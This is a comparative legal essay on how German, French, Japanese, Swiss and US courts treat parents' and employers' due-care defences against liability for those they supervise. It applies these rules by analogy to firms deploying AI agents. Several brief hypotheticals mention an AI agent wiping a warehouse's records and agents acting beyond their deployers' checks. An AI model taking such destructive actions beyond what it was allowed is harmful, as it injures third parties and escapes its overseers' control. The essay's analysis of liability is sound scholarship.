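The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the judgment and dismissed the claim. It held that parents of a normally developed 13-year-old who obeys their basic rules usually do enough if they explain that such file sharing is illegal and forbid it. They don't have to block access, monitor the child's internet use or search the computer unless they have concrete signs that the child is disobeying. These parents had no such signs, so they had no duty to make monthly checks, and it did not matter that the father had done his badly.

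One of the court's reasons was that regular checks without cause would conflict with parents' duty under the Civil Code to take account of a child's growing ability and need to act independently and responsibly. This reason does not apply to software, because nobody is raising it to become independent.

The court also considered a file-sharing child much less dangerous to others than one who misbehaves in traffic or plays with fire. The record companies argued that file sharing on a mass scale does them considerable harm even if each infringement is small. The judges accepted this but still refused to make each household monitor its children. They weighed the harm from one child against the burden on one family. That is a natural way to decide a lawsuit, but it can leave the victims with a large total loss when millions of families are in the same position.

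The judges said that children occasionally break rules, but held that this alone did not oblige parents to check that a ban was being obeyed. The boy had told the police that he thought he was only downloading songs and did not know he was making them available to others, which suggests that his parents' explanation had not been very thorough. The court said that a sensible 13-year-old with no record of bad behaviour did not need an especially thorough explanation.

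### Warning signs and what parents do not know

Parents must watch more closely once they know of a problem. Teaching slides from the Universität Würzburg list aggression, playing with fire and theft among the tendencies that courts take into account. LG Ingolstadt repeats a related rule from a 1984 decision of the Bundesgerichtshof that parents must supervise more intensively the less successful their upbringing of the child has been. Parents whose child has repeatedly ignored a ban therefore cannot expect a court to accept that repeating it was enough.

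A weakness of this rule is that it gives supervisors a reason not to look, because their duty to act begins only with knowledge. The icons were on the boy's desktop for almost four months before the investigators found the files. If the father had noticed them, he would have had to act. Because he apparently hadn't, he owed nothing more than the original ban. Strict liability similarly gives the firm Arlen and Kraakman describe a reason not to discover its own wrongs. The temptation is probably small for parents, since most want to know what their children are doing anyway, but it would be larger for someone who supervises only to avoid liability.

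Courts could reduce the problem by counting signs that a supervisor paying ordinary attention would have seen. But they would then have to decide how much attention is ordinary, and the court in *Morpheus* held that parents need not look at the computer at all.

### What a parent has to bring to court

Modest evidence can satisfy a German court. In Ingolstadt, the father said his daughter had ridden since she was three and was on her third or fourth bicycle. She had received a week of traffic education before starting school, and from the age of five had gone on family rides of up to 20 kilometres once or twice a month. The family had passed the junction many times, and he had told her to take special care there. On the day of the accident, she was taking homework to a sick classmate who lived 300 to 400 metres away.

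The court believed him and dismissed the claim without hearing other witnesses on how the girl rode. His account was detailed and would have been hard to invent, but he stood to lose €5,720, and the car's owner could do little to contradict him. Reversing the burden of proof helps a victim less if a judge will accept the defendant's own description of his care.

The court also declined to infer anything about the father's supervision from the collision, which it attributed to a momentary lapse by a seven-year-old. The Cologne judges, by contrast, had inferred poor supervision from the presence of the file-sharing software. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because a well-trained child can still make a mistake at a junction, whereas a working block on new programs should have stopped the installation.

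Parents need not spy on a child to test whether training has worked. AG Kempten's *Endurteil v. 19.02.2025* (2025), a local court judgment, cleared a couple who had let their son travel to school alone. They did not have to follow him secretly to see whether he obeyed the traffic rules, because they knew how he rode and they exchanged information with other parents in a neighbourhood WhatsApp group. Monitoring him through the group took little effort, since it relied on people who were on the street anyway. It may well have been more informative than an occasional secret trip, though it depended on neighbours reporting what they saw.

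### France kept the words and dropped the defence

French parents once had a similar defence. Under the Civil Code of 1804, they had to pay for harm done by a minor child living with them unless they proved that they could not have prevented the act. For most of the twentieth century, courts treated this as a presumption of fault, which parents could rebut by proving that they had brought up and supervised the child properly. The exception is still in the code, now in article 1242, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, has removed nearly all its effect.

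The change began with the Fullenwarth case in 1984. A seven-year-old had shot an arrow at a playmate from a bow he had made, blinding him in one eye. The shooter's father objected that the lower court had not asked whether a child that young understood what he was doing. The Cour de cassation held that the parents' liability required only an act by the child that directly caused the damage.

Parents could still try to avoid liability by proving good supervision until the Bertrand case in 1997. A 12-year-old on a bicycle had collided with a motorcycle and injured its rider. The court held that only the victim's own fault or *force majeure*, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted, would free the father from liability. The lower court had therefore been right not to ask whether he had supervised his son badly. A child's behaviour hardly ever counts as an outside event,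 so in practice parents could rarely rely on *force majeure*.

In the Levert case, decided four years later, one schoolboy had injured another's eye during rugby at break time. The lower court dismissed the claim because the boy had done nothing wrong. The Cour de cassation disagreed and held that the parents' liability did not depend on fault by the child. The full court confirmed this in December 2002.

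French law is oddly stricter with parents than with people who cause harm themselves. An adult who injures another in a friendly game without breaking the rules usually owes the injured player nothing, but the parents of a child who does the same thing have to pay. Critics have objected to this since *Levert*.

In June 2024 the full court went further and held that parents who share parental authority are both liable, even when the child lives with only one of them. A parent who lives elsewhere has few chances to watch the child, so this liability has little to do with supervision. In effect, French parents guarantee payment for the harm their children cause.

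The French and German provisions were once fairly close, and almost all of the difference today comes from how judges read them rather than from anything legislators asked for. Someone drafting a due-care defence therefore cannot be sure how much of it courts will uphold, or how little supervision they will accept as enough.

### Who was really paying

Household insurance made the French change much easier. French home insurance usually covers the family's liability to others, including for harm the children cause. Under the Insurance Code, if the policyholder is responsible for someone who causes harm, the insurer cannot refuse to pay merely because that person acted deliberately. So when the court took away the parents' defence, insurers bore most of the cost and passed it on to everyone who buys home insurance, and few families faced ruin over something a child had done.

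The French rule probably does little to make parents supervise better, because an insured parent's premium hardly depends on how closely he watches his child, which the insurer cannot observe. Its main effect is to compensate victims. Uninsured parents have a strong reason to take care, but they are the least likely to be able to pay.

In Germany, private liability insurance is also common, but it normally covers only what the policyholder legally owes. If the parents supervised properly, their insurer can use the defence to refuse the claim. Many insurers sell an extension that covers damage by children too young to be liable, even when nobody owes the victim anything. Some parents pay extra for it, partly to stay on good terms with neighbours whose windows and cars their children damage. This is weak evidence that even the people the defence protects find it awkward to leave victims with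 the losses.

### Japan's long-unused defence

Japanese law gives parents a defence worded almost the same as Germany's. Under article 714 of Japan's Civil Code, anyone legally required to supervise a person who cannot understand his or her responsibility must pay for the harm that person does. The supervisor avoids liability by proving that he or she met the duty or that the harm would have happened anyway. Among children, the article applies mainly to those up to about 12. Older children are usually liable themselves, and a victim who wants the parents to pay as well must prove that the parents were negligent.

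For decades Japanese courts hardly ever accepted parents' proof of supervision, because judges could nearly always find some failure of upbringing behind an accident. Parents of young children were in effect strictly liable, although the code gave them a defence.

The Supreme Court changed this in April 2015. In 2004 an 11-year-old was practising free kicks at a goal in his school's playground after lessons when a ball flew over the gate and into the road. An 85-year-old motorcyclist swerved to avoid it, fell and broke his leg. He died of pneumonia more than a year later. The trial court awarded his family about ¥15 million and the appeal court about ¥11.8 million.

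The Supreme Court rejected the whole claim. The boy had been using a goal in an open playground in the ordinary way, and a shot at it would not normally have reached the road. The court held that when children are out of their parents' sight, the parents' duty is to teach them not to endanger others, and that such teaching is necessarily general. If a child injures someone through an act that is not normally dangerous to people, the parents have not failed in their duty unless there are special circumstances, such as their being able to foresee that specific act. These parents had given their son the usual guidance, and nobody could have expected them to foresee this kick.

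The Japanese decision is close to the German rules on play. In both countries, general instruction is enough for ordinary behaviour, and parents must do more only if there is something specific to foresee. But the Japanese ruling covers only acts that are not normally dangerous, so it does not give the same protection to parents whose child throws stones at passing cars.

In March 2016 Japan's Supreme Court decided a case about the supervision of an adult. In 2007 a 91-year-old man with dementia had left his house while his 85-year-old wife dozed, walked onto a railway line and been killed by a train. The railway company, JR Tokai, claimed about ¥7.2 million for the disruption. A district court ordered the wife and the eldest son to pay all of it, and an appeal court then ordered the wife alone to pay half. The family had switched off a chime that sounded when someone went through a door,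 and this counted against them.

The Supreme Court held that neither of them had to pay. Being someone's wife or eldest son does not by itself create a legal duty to supervise. Relatives can still owe a supervisor's duty if the circumstances as a whole show that they have taken on the supervision. Courts must consider factors including the relative's own health, whether the two live together, how often they are in contact, who manages the money and who provides the care. The wife needed care herself and the son had lived far away for many years, so neither could control what the old man did. The majority did not reach the question of whether his walk onto the line was ordinary or foreseeable. Two judges considered the son a supervisor but thought he had done enough.

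This test spares people who could not have prevented the harm, but it makes relatives more likely to be liable the more they choose to help. A daughter who moves in, takes over her father's bank account and arranges his care is at greater risk than a brother who doesn't help. If enough people understood the rule, it could discourage the supervision that protects outsiders. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

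The railway had to bear its own loss, which it could presumably absorb. An injured pedestrian would find that harder, and some Japanese cities have responded with insurance. Yamato, near Tokyo, began buying liability cover for residents with dementia in 2017. Kobe followed in 2019 with a scheme that can pay victims even where no relative is liable. The city funds it through a tax of ¥400 a year per taxpayer.

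### American claimants have to prove the failure

In most of the United States, parents do not need a defence of this kind because the victim has to prove negligent supervision. The usual statement of the rule is section 316 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1965. Parents must use reasonable care to control a minor child to keep the child from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. The duty applies only if they know or have reason to know that they can control the child, and know or should know that they need to and have an opportunity to do so.

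The last condition usually decides the case. A claimant who cannot show that the parents knew of earlier, similar behaviour will often lose, and the evidence of what parents knew lies mostly in conversations at home. Nearly all states also have statutes that make parents pay for some deliberate damage by their children without proof of parental fault, but most cap the amount.

Once parents know what their child has done, American courts can expect them to keep acting. In *Boston v. Athearn* (2014), a school told a Georgia couple that their son had helped create a fake Facebook profile that mocked a classmate. They punished him but did not make him take it down, and it stayed online for another 11 months. The state's Court of Appeals held that a jury could find the parents negligent for that period, though not for failing to prevent the profile's creation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility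 Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) uses a cyberbullying case to support the principle that parents have a continuing duty to supervise after notice, and would apply it to companies whose AI agents begin to do harm.

The prosecutions of James and Jennifer Crumbley show how far a known danger can raise a parent's duty to supervise. Their 15-year-old son killed four students at a Michigan high school in November 2021 with a pistol his father bought four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, the school had called the parents in over his drawing of a gun with the words "The thoughts won't stop. Help me." They did not mention the pistol to the school or take their son home. In 2024 separate juries convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison.

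The jurors could convict if they found gross negligence or a failure to carry out the parents' legal duty to control their child. These were criminal trials with extreme facts, and the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so we can infer little from them about a parent who has missed an ambiguous sign. But they show that a court may consider several signs together, and that what parents already know about their child can make precautions such as locking up a weapon essential.

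### Whether liability makes parents supervise

Lawyers have long argued about these rules, but there is little evidence on whether they change parents' behaviour. There seems to be no good study of whether French children caused fewer accidents after 1997, or whether Japanese parents became more relaxed after 2015. Such a study would be difficult because insurance weakens the effect of any change, few parents know the case law, and only accidents that lead to a dispute reach the courts.

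The best evidence comes from a related kind of rule, the child access prevention laws that many American states have. These impose liability, usually criminal, on adults who let children get hold of guns. Because states passed them at different times, researchers can compare changes in states that adopted one with changes elsewhere. *Child Access Prevention Laws and Juvenile Firearm-Related Homicides* (Anderson, Sabia and Tekin, 2021) did this with FBI homicide records from 1985 to 2013 and found that the laws were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides by juveniles. Homicides by adults did not fall, and neither did juvenile homicides without guns, so a general decline in violence is less likely to explain the result.

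*Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children Aged 0 to 14 Years* (Azad and colleagues, 2020) covers deaths between 1991 and 2016. Laws that penalised negligent storage were associated with a 13% fall in gun deaths. Laws that applied only to reckless conduct, such as knowingly handing a child a gun, showed no such association. States that pass strict storage laws may differ from others in ways these comparisons miss, but the results fit the homicide study, in which the states with the strictest storage standard accounted for most of the effect.

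Both studies concern a single precaution, locking up the gun, which parents can take once and police can check. They support the idea that liability can get people to install a constraint. Neither tested whether liability gets people to keep watching a child day after day, which is the main concern of section 832 and article 714.

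## Employers who can clear themselves under German, Swiss and Japanese law

The codes that gave parents a due-care defence also gave employers one, but judges have applied the employers' defence much more strictly. Section 831 of the German Civil Code (*BGB*) makes anyone who uses another person for a task liable for harm that person unlawfully causes to others in carrying it out. The employer avoids liability by proving that it took due care in choosing the worker and, where the job requires it, in supplying equipment and directing the work, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. Courts also require proof of supervision after hiring, so a haulier that chose a careful driver five years ago must show how it has checked his driving since.

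Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, the victim must prove that the worker unlawfully caused the harm while doing the job, but not that the worker was careless. The law then presumes that the employer was itself at fault. France and England instead make employers vicariously liable, and employers there cannot clear themselves by proving that they took care.

The drafters of the German code knew of the stricter rule, which the Italian jurist Bartolus had formulated in the fourteenth century and France had put in its own code. Wicke (2012), in *Vicarious Liability*, attributes the German choice to nineteenth-century liberalism and the influence of scholars who built private law on Roman sources and made fault its moral basis. The usual account adds that the drafters worried about workshops, farms and households, few of which could then insure against a servant's mistakes. That concern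 is weaker now because, as Wicke notes, employers can insure and pass the premium on to their customers.

### The manager in between

Section 831 is easy to apply to a master with one coachman, but harder to apply to a firm whose owner has never met the worker who caused the accident. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court until 1945, resolved this difficulty in the owner's favour. It held that where employees work in a hierarchy, the owner need only prove that he chose and supervised the senior employee with care. German lawyers call this decentralised exoneration.

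The Bundesgerichtshof applied the rule to a country estate in BGH (1951). The estate's manager had sent a sixteen-year-old labourer to transport petrol with a horse, which bolted and seriously injured the claimant. The owner said that the horse was gentle and pulled a milk wagon every day, and that the boy was a careful driver. The appeal court held the owner liable because he had taken no interest in the trip and the manager had told the boy only to drive carefully, which the court considered too little instruction for someone so young with a difficult horse. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back because the owner mainly had to prove that he had selected and supervised the manager with care.

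Owners of bigger firms had to prove less about the person who did the harm. A carter with a single employee would have had to defend those instructions himself, while the estate owner only had to show that he had picked a good manager and supervised him. If the manager was careless that morning, the victim could sue the manager and the boy, but neither was likely to have much money.

Critics argued that the owner should also have to prove that the manager had been careful with the people below him. Otherwise, they said, a business with plenty of capital could escape liability while its victims pursued senior employees who couldn't pay large damages. They pointed to section 278 of the German Civil Code, which makes a party to a contract liable for its helpers' fault as if the fault were its own.

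The BGH replied that the code treats contract and tort differently, and that the legislature would have written a special rule for large enterprises if it had wanted one, since they already existed when it passed the code. This is a fair point against importing section 278. But the code has no provision limiting the owner's proof to the manager either. The Reichsgericht had derived that limit from fairness and the purpose of section 831, so the BGH was requiring explicit statutory text for its critics' rule although its own rule had none.

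A firm could build the same hierarchy out of software by testing one coordinating agent thoroughly and letting that agent hand work to subagents that nobody at the firm has examined. If a court applied the 1951 rule by analogy, evidence about the coordinating agent would be enough to clear the firm.

### The duty to organise

The estate owner kept one duty he could not delegate, which was to set up a system of controls that would ensure reasonable supervision. If the system was defective, he was liable for his own negligence under section 823, the code's general rule on wrongful harm. A court would then look beyond what the manager told the boy and ask whether the owner had assigned anyone to decide who could carry petrol and with which horse.

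This duty restored much of the protection that victims had lost through decentralised exoneration. But under section 823 the claimant normally has to prove the defendant's fault. An outsider who relies on the duty therefore gives up a presumption of fault concerning one worker and has to prove how the whole firm is run.

The Bundesgerichtshof dealt with part of this difficulty in 1968, in a case about a poultry farmer who lost more than 4,000 hens after a vet vaccinated them from a bad batch. It held that once the victim shows a defective product caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault, since it can reconstruct what happened in its plant and the victim can't. For manufacturers, the organisational duty thus came with its own reversed burden of proof.

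Courts also raised the standard of supervision where the work was dangerous. In January 1989 a freight container exploded at a railway station and damaged vehicles and installations. In BGH (1996), docket number VI ZR 408/94, the Bundesgerichtshof set aside the appeal judgment the claimant had challenged. It held that an employer whose staff transport dangerous goods can satisfy its duty only by checking on them at regular intervals, so it cannot rely on its drivers' good record. This duty is stricter than that of a parent in Germany, who may let a sensible seven-year-old play unobserved.

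Courts also got around the defence by treating the wrongdoer as a representative of the firm. Under section 31 of the code, an association is liable for the wrongs of its board and other representatives and cannot escape by proving it took care. The courts apply this rule to companies. In BGH's *Urteil vom 30. 10. 1967* (1967), a lender that financed car purchases sued a credit-information agency with offices in sixteen cities over false reports about borrowers. The man who ran the Bonn office was formally only a commercial agent, but the Bundesgerichtshof treated him as the agency's representative. Decentralised exoneration had rewarded firms for putting a manager between the owner and the work, but under this reading of section 31, the wrongs of some of those managers counted as the firm's own.

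### Turning accidents into contracts

Section 278 leaves the firm no excuse. A teaching text from the Universität des Saarlandes' *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht* explains that the firm bears the whole risk of its helper's misconduct in contract but is liable in tort only for its own presumed fault. This gave German courts a reason to find contracts, or something like them, in what looked like ordinary accidents.

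The best-known example is the Reichsgericht's *RG v. 7.12.1911, RGZ 78, 239*. A woman who had already bought several things in a department store asked to see a particular pattern in the linoleum section. The assistant set two other rolls aside without securing them, and they fell on the woman and her child, knocking both to the ground. The shock led her not to buy the linoleum.

No sale had taken place, so there was no contract of sale to break. But the Reichsgericht held that asking to see goods with a view to buying them creates a legal relationship similar to a contract, in which each side must take care of the other's health and property. The store had used its assistant to perform that duty, so it was liable for his carelessness under section 278. The court reasoned that most people would find it unjust if only section 831 applied, because a store that proved it had taken care would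 leave the injured customer to sue an employee who usually had no money.

In 1976 the Bundesgerichtshof went further. A fourteen-year-old girl had slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while her mother was shopping. The girl wasn't buying anything, but the court extended the store's duty towards her mother to cover her too. In 2002 the legislature wrote pre-contractual duties into the code.

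Swiss courts have used the same method. In *BGE 70 II 215*, a spectator standing near a fireworks display was hurt. The Bundesgericht, Switzerland's highest court, thought the organiser might be able to clear itself, because its worker might have kept the same distance even if the organiser had warned him about the spectators. The court left that question open and held the organiser liable in contract, although the claimant had not relied on contract.

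None of this helps someone who was never a customer. If the linoleum had fallen out of a window onto a passer-by, that person could have relied only on section 831 and the duty to organise. The warehouse whose records an AI agent wiped is in the same position. Contract law weakened the defence most, and it did so for people who could in principle have bargained with the firm.

A passer-by may also be able to recover from the employer through German labour law. An employee who causes harm at work by slight negligence can require the employer to cover the victim's claim, and the victim can take over that right and collect from the employer. Tanoue, in *Die Haftung des Arbeitnehmers in Japan*, points out the odd result that an employer that has cleared itself towards the victim can still end up paying. An AI agent has no such right against its deployer, so a due-care defence would protect deployers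 more fully than section 831 protects employers.

In 1967 the Federal Ministry of Justice published a draft law that would have abolished the employer's defence. An employer would have been liable alongside any worker who intentionally or negligently committed a wrong on the job. The draft never became law, and section 831 also survived the 2002 reform of damages law. Perhaps the courts had removed most of the pressure for change, since by then they had developed what Wicke calls "numerous paths to evade or circumvent" the defence.

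### The Swiss shaft frame

Article 55 of the Swiss Code of Obligations has nearly the same structure. An employer is liable for harm its workers cause in their work unless it proves that it took all the care the circumstances required, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. In *BGE 84 II 381*, the Bundesgericht limited this liability to someone whose position allows him to prevent the harm by instructing the person who causes it, which excludes an equal partner in a business.

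The leading decision is the Bundesgericht's *Haftung des Geschäftsherrn für Schäden aus Produktemängeln* (BGE 110 II 456), known as the *Schachtrahmen* case after the concrete frame that sits on top of a manhole shaft. In October 1980 a digger was lifting a 690-kilogram frame by two metal loops set into the concrete when one loop tore out and the frame crushed a building worker's right foot. He spent about three months in hospital and could not work for a year. He sued the frame's manufacturer for about 69,000 francs, plus 15,000 for pain and suffering.

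An expert found three manufacturing faults. The loop sat at the wrong angle, so one end carried most of the load. Its ends differed in length, and the concrete did not fully surround them. Someone had probably knocked the loop while the concrete was setting, and a touch of a trowel was enough to do that. None of these faults was visible from outside.

The cantonal court in Bern accepted the manufacturer's defence. The workers had done this simple job for years, and a foreman made spot checks. The judges thought it unrealistic to require someone to stand behind the workers the whole time. They also thought an inspection would have found nothing, since the loops had already held at least twice.

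The Bundesgericht largely agreed that the company could rely on the workers without constant reminders and that a sterner warning would not have prevented this slip. But besides choosing, instructing and supervising workers properly, an employer must organise the work sensibly and, if this can prevent harm to others, inspect the finished product. The company argued that carrying each frame into the yard by its loops was practically a test. The judges replied that a proper test would use more than the normal load.

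They were less sure that such a test was feasible, because pulling hard on the loops might loosen them invisibly and cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. They left this open, but if no suitable test existed, the company had to choose a design that made it almost certain that the loops would hold. The company knew of such a design, since in 1979 or 1980 it had started putting barbs on the loops and using three loops on lopsided frames. The frame that fell, which it delivered in September 1980, had two loops and no barbs.

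In the *Schachtrahmen* decision, the company lost even though its workers were experienced and a foreman made spot checks. The court asked what would have stopped the accident at reasonable cost, and treated supervision of the workers as only one possible answer. The deployer of a purchasing agent would be in a similar position if it had chosen a reputable product and read the logs every week but never blocked the agent's access to strangers' websites.

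The judges did warn courts not to use hindsight to demand what nobody could have done, since it is easy to name the measure that would have prevented a failure once everyone knows its cause. It is debatable how far they followed their own advice, because a duty to design out a danger with near certainty leaves a manufacturer little room to clear itself. According to BIICL's *Federal Supreme Court, 9 October 1984 (Schachtrahmen-case)*, a summary by a British institute of comparative law, the decision replaced a much easier standard from an earlier case about a thermostat. But the safer frame was cheap and the company was already making it, so the demand was far from impossible to meet.

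### Japan's missing defence

Article 715 of Japan's Civil Code makes employers liable for harm that employees do in the course of the business, unless the employer took reasonable care in appointing and supervising them or the harm would have occurred even with such care. In a case about a farmer whose son caused an accident while working for him, the Supreme Court of Japan held that an employer who wants this exemption must plead and prove it. The farmer had only denied the claim, which was not enough.

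In Japan, employers who plead this defence hardly ever succeed. Tanoue reported in the 1970s that Japanese courts had long disregarded the provision that lets employers clear themselves, and held them liable whenever the employee was at fault. Nobody seems to have published a count of the cases, but this description fits how the Supreme Court discusses Article 715 of the Civil Code. Shibata 柴田 collects the Court's rulings since 1957 in *民法715条に基づく使用者の負担および使用者と被用者との求償関係に関する一考察（一）*. In them, the Court justifies employers' liability by the profit that employers make from their workers' activity and the risk that a growing business creates, and hardly mentions poor supervision.

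This happened without an amendment. Matsumoto's *Tort law in Japan* (2015) describes judges who sometimes depart from the wording of the code, and says the code's compilers expected courts to adapt tort law to a changing society. Scholars encouraged the courts to do so. Ushiyama (牛山), in *民法第七一五条における「事業ノ執行二付キ」の意義*, attributes the academic interest in Article 715 to the practical aim of moving employers towards liability without fault, so that the losses caused by growing enterprises would be allocated reasonably. The Supreme Court revived the parents' defence in 2015 but did not do the same for employers. The two articles have similar wording but are now applied differently, perhaps because parents don't raise children for profit.

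Employers' care still counts in Japan, but at a later stage. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *2018 (Ju) 1429*, decided in February 2020, a truck driver had killed a cyclist while turning at a junction in 2010. His employer, a haulier with capital of at least ¥30 billion, had chosen not to insure all its vehicles. It paid one of the victim's sons ¥13 million. The other son sued the driver, who paid about ¥15.5 million into an official account for him and then sought reimbursement from the company.

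The appeal court rejected the driver's claim against his employer because it thought the driver should ultimately pay. The Supreme Court held that he could recover a fair share from the employer. That share depends on the size of the business, the working conditions, how the accident happened and what the employer had done to prevent accidents or spread their cost. The trial court had put the driver's own share at a quarter. Two Supreme Court judges thought that the share left to a large haulier's driver should often be very small, and sometimes nothing.

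Under this arrangement, the victim is paid first, and the employer's precautions affect only how it splits the bill with its worker. A careful employer can still pay less, but not at the victim's expense. The saving is small for a big company with poorly paid drivers, and a company that uses an AI agent has no worker to split the bill with.

### What wore the defence down

One explanation for all this is that courts didn't want to leave victims without compensation. The Reichsgericht gave that reason explicitly in 1911. The Japanese courts were less direct, but their rulings consistently focus on sharing losses fairly. The two judges in the truck case reasoned that a firm with many drivers can predict its accidents and budget for them, while one accident can ruin a driver.

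The need to compensate victims cannot fully explain these decisions. In 1951 the BGH upheld decentralised exoneration even though it knew that victims might be left with employees who couldn't pay. The Swiss building worker already had a monthly pension of 606 francs from the public accident insurer, which had also paid 80% of his wages while he could not work. Although these payments did not cover everything he claimed, the Bundesgericht did not base its decision on his needs.

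The other explanation is that employers could prove they had followed sound procedures even when their precautions did little to prevent harm. The shaft frame case is the clearest example, because everything the manufacturer proved about its workers was true but had nothing to do with the loop. Similarly, the estate owner could have cleared himself with evidence about his manager that had no bearing on the horse. But this explanation doesn't fit the linoleum case, where the Reichsgericht said nothing about how the store supervised its staff, and the Japanese rulings show little sign of it.

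The cases suggest that judges took the defence away when they worried about compensation, as they did for German customers and in Japan. They kept it but demanded better proof when they worried that the employer's proof had little to do with the accident, as in the *Schachtrahmen* and exploding-container cases. A legislature that gave deployers a due-care defence could expect judges to raise both concerns. Insurance or a compensation fund might ease the concern about compensation, but only a demanding standard of proof would address the concern about irrelevant proof.

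Shibata uses arithmetic to show that the problem is worse with large employers. Suppose each worker is careful enough to have only a 1% chance of making a mistake in 1,000 days. A shop with 100 such workers has about a 37% chance of avoiding any mistakes in that period, and a firm with 1,000 has a 0.004% chance. The large firm can truthfully prove that it chose and supervised everyone well, yet its workers' mistakes will keep harming people. Copies of the same AI agent may do worse, because they share flaws and can fail together.

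The defence is also weak in Spain, where Wicke reports that it has become virtually impossible for an employer to rebut the presumption of fault. Austria, by contrast, generally makes the victim prove that the employer was at fault or that the worker was unfit for the job. Most other European codes never had the defence.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the rule can answer that the courts improved it more than they abandoned it. Ban 班 (2012), in *雇主责任的归责原则与劳动者解放*, compares German, Japanese and English law and concludes that purely no-fault employers' liability does not exist and that the world is not moving towards it. In Ban's view, employers are liable fundamentally because of a flaw in how they organise the enterprise. A worker's slight negligence is only a by-product of that flaw, so the employer should bear the loss and the worker should not be liable. On this account, the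 duty to organise is the correct reading of section 831, and a firm should still be able to clear itself by showing that its organisation was not at fault.

This argument has some merit. The German and Swiss courts kept asking what the firm could have done, and the *Schachtrahmen* judges found a definite answer. A defence also gives firms an extra incentive to supervise, which strict liability would remove. But Ban's claim is hard to reconcile with Japanese law, under which a well-organised haulier is liable for a driver's momentary lapse. If courts treat any accident as proof that the organisation was flawed, organisational fault is the same as strict liability.

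One practical advantage of Ban's account for AI agents is that it does not require the worker to have committed a wrong. Section 831 doesn't require the worker to have been careless either. The 1967 draft did, and so do the Japanese courts, which have refused to hold an employer liable under Article 715 when the worker was not mentally responsible for what he did. That requirement is a problem for software, because a tool cannot commit a wrong. A rule about the firm's own organisation lets the court start with what the deployer allowed the agent to do and what safeguards it had in place to stop the agent.

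## Prevention defences in American harassment law and British bribery law

German and Japanese law gave employers a due-care defence, which judges narrowed over decades. American law began without such a defence, but in 1998 the Supreme Court created one for harassment by supervisors. Britain's Parliament has since written similar defences into new crimes that companies can commit. The American experience is especially useful because researchers have studied how firms responded and which of their measures helped.

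### The American default

Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the American form of vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. As in France and England, an employer cannot avoid this liability by proving that it took care.

Under the traditional test, an act falls within the scope of employment if it is the kind of thing the employee's job involves, happens at roughly the usual time and place of work, and is done at least partly to serve the employer. An act can meet this test even if the employer forbade it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (1998) gives the example of a salesperson who lies to a customer. Even if company policy banned the lie, the employer is liable because the salesperson was trying to increase its sales.

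Some courts hold employers liable even when the employee wasn't trying to serve them. In 1968 a federal appeals court held the US government liable after a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship at night, opened the valves of the drydock where the ship was being repaired. He was not trying to help the Coast Guard, but the judges thought damage around the dock was a typical risk of keeping a crew there.

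The scope-of-employment test is flexible, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998). Courts once treated smoking at work as outside the scope of employment and now generally treat it as inside. The treatment changed because judges changed their minds about who should bear the loss, even though employees' reasons for smoking stayed the same.

The usual justifications for *respondeat superior* are the same as in Japan and Germany. The business profits from the work that creates the risk, and it can insure and pay more easily than its employees can. Neither justification depends on the employer having done anything wrong, so proof of care is irrelevant. Both seem to apply to AI agents too, although whether the rule itself covers them is unsettled.

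### The lifeguard and the saleswoman

Beth Ann Faragher worked part-time as an ocean lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990. Two of her supervisors repeatedly touched female lifeguards and made lewd remarks, and she alleged that one told her to date him or clean the toilets for a year. The city adopted a policy against sexual harassment in 1986 but never circulated it among the beach staff. The two supervisors and many of the lifeguards had never heard of it.

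Kimberly Ellerth was a salesperson in Chicago for Burlington Industries, which had more than 22,000 employees. She said that a vice president harassed her for over a year and hinted that he would damage her career if she resisted. He never carried out the threats, and she won a promotion. She knew that Burlington had a policy against harassment but told nobody in authority about the vice president's conduct. She kept it from her immediate supervisor because he would have had a duty to report it.

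*Respondeat superior* did not cover either case. A supervisor who harasses someone usually acts for personal reasons, so the Supreme Court treated harassment as generally outside the scope of employment. But it also recognised that the employer's authority makes harassment by a supervisor harder to resist. Telling a colleague to go away is less risky for an employee than saying it to someone who sets her hours and pay.

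The Court therefore made employers vicariously liable for a hostile working environment that a supervisor creates, but gave them a defence. The employer must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. The Court wanted to encourage employers to set up complaint procedures and employees to use them before the harassment became severe.

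A company cannot use the defence if the harassment leads to a "tangible employment action", such as dismissal, demotion or an undesirable transfer. Any colleague can insult or injure someone, but cutting her pay requires the company's authority. The Court therefore treats such a decision as the company's own act and holds the company liable however good its policy was.

Boca Raton lost without getting a chance to prove the defence. The city had failed to circulate its policy or keep track of what the beach supervisors were doing, and the policy did not assure employees that they could complain without going through the harasser. The Court said that a small employer might take enough care informally, but that a city with many scattered departments could not. It let Burlington return to the trial court to try to prove the defence.

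The employer has to prove both parts, so due care alone is not enough. Read literally, the defence leaves a careful employer liable if the employee complained at once and did nothing unreasonable. Some lower courts have found that too harsh and have excused employers that responded quickly. Under the Supreme Court's wording, though, a deployer would nearly always lose in a case like that of the warehouse whose records an AI agent wiped, because the warehouse had no complaint procedure to ignore and no warning that the agent was coming. A legislature that copied only the first part of the defence would give deployers much more protection than the Court gave employers.

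The Court later limited the cases in which employers need the defence. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), it held that a supervisor is someone with the power to take tangible employment actions against the victim. For harassment by anyone else, the victim must generally prove that the employer was negligent. One of the men in Faragher's case mainly assigned the lifeguards' daily work and supervised their training, so he might not count as a supervisor today.

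### Punitive damages and good faith

A year after the harassment cases, the Court gave careful employers a different kind of protection. Carole Kolstad, an employee of the American Dental Association, lost a promotion to a man. A jury found that the association had discriminated against her and awarded her $52,718 in back pay, but the trial judge did not let the jurors consider punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and come on top of compensation.

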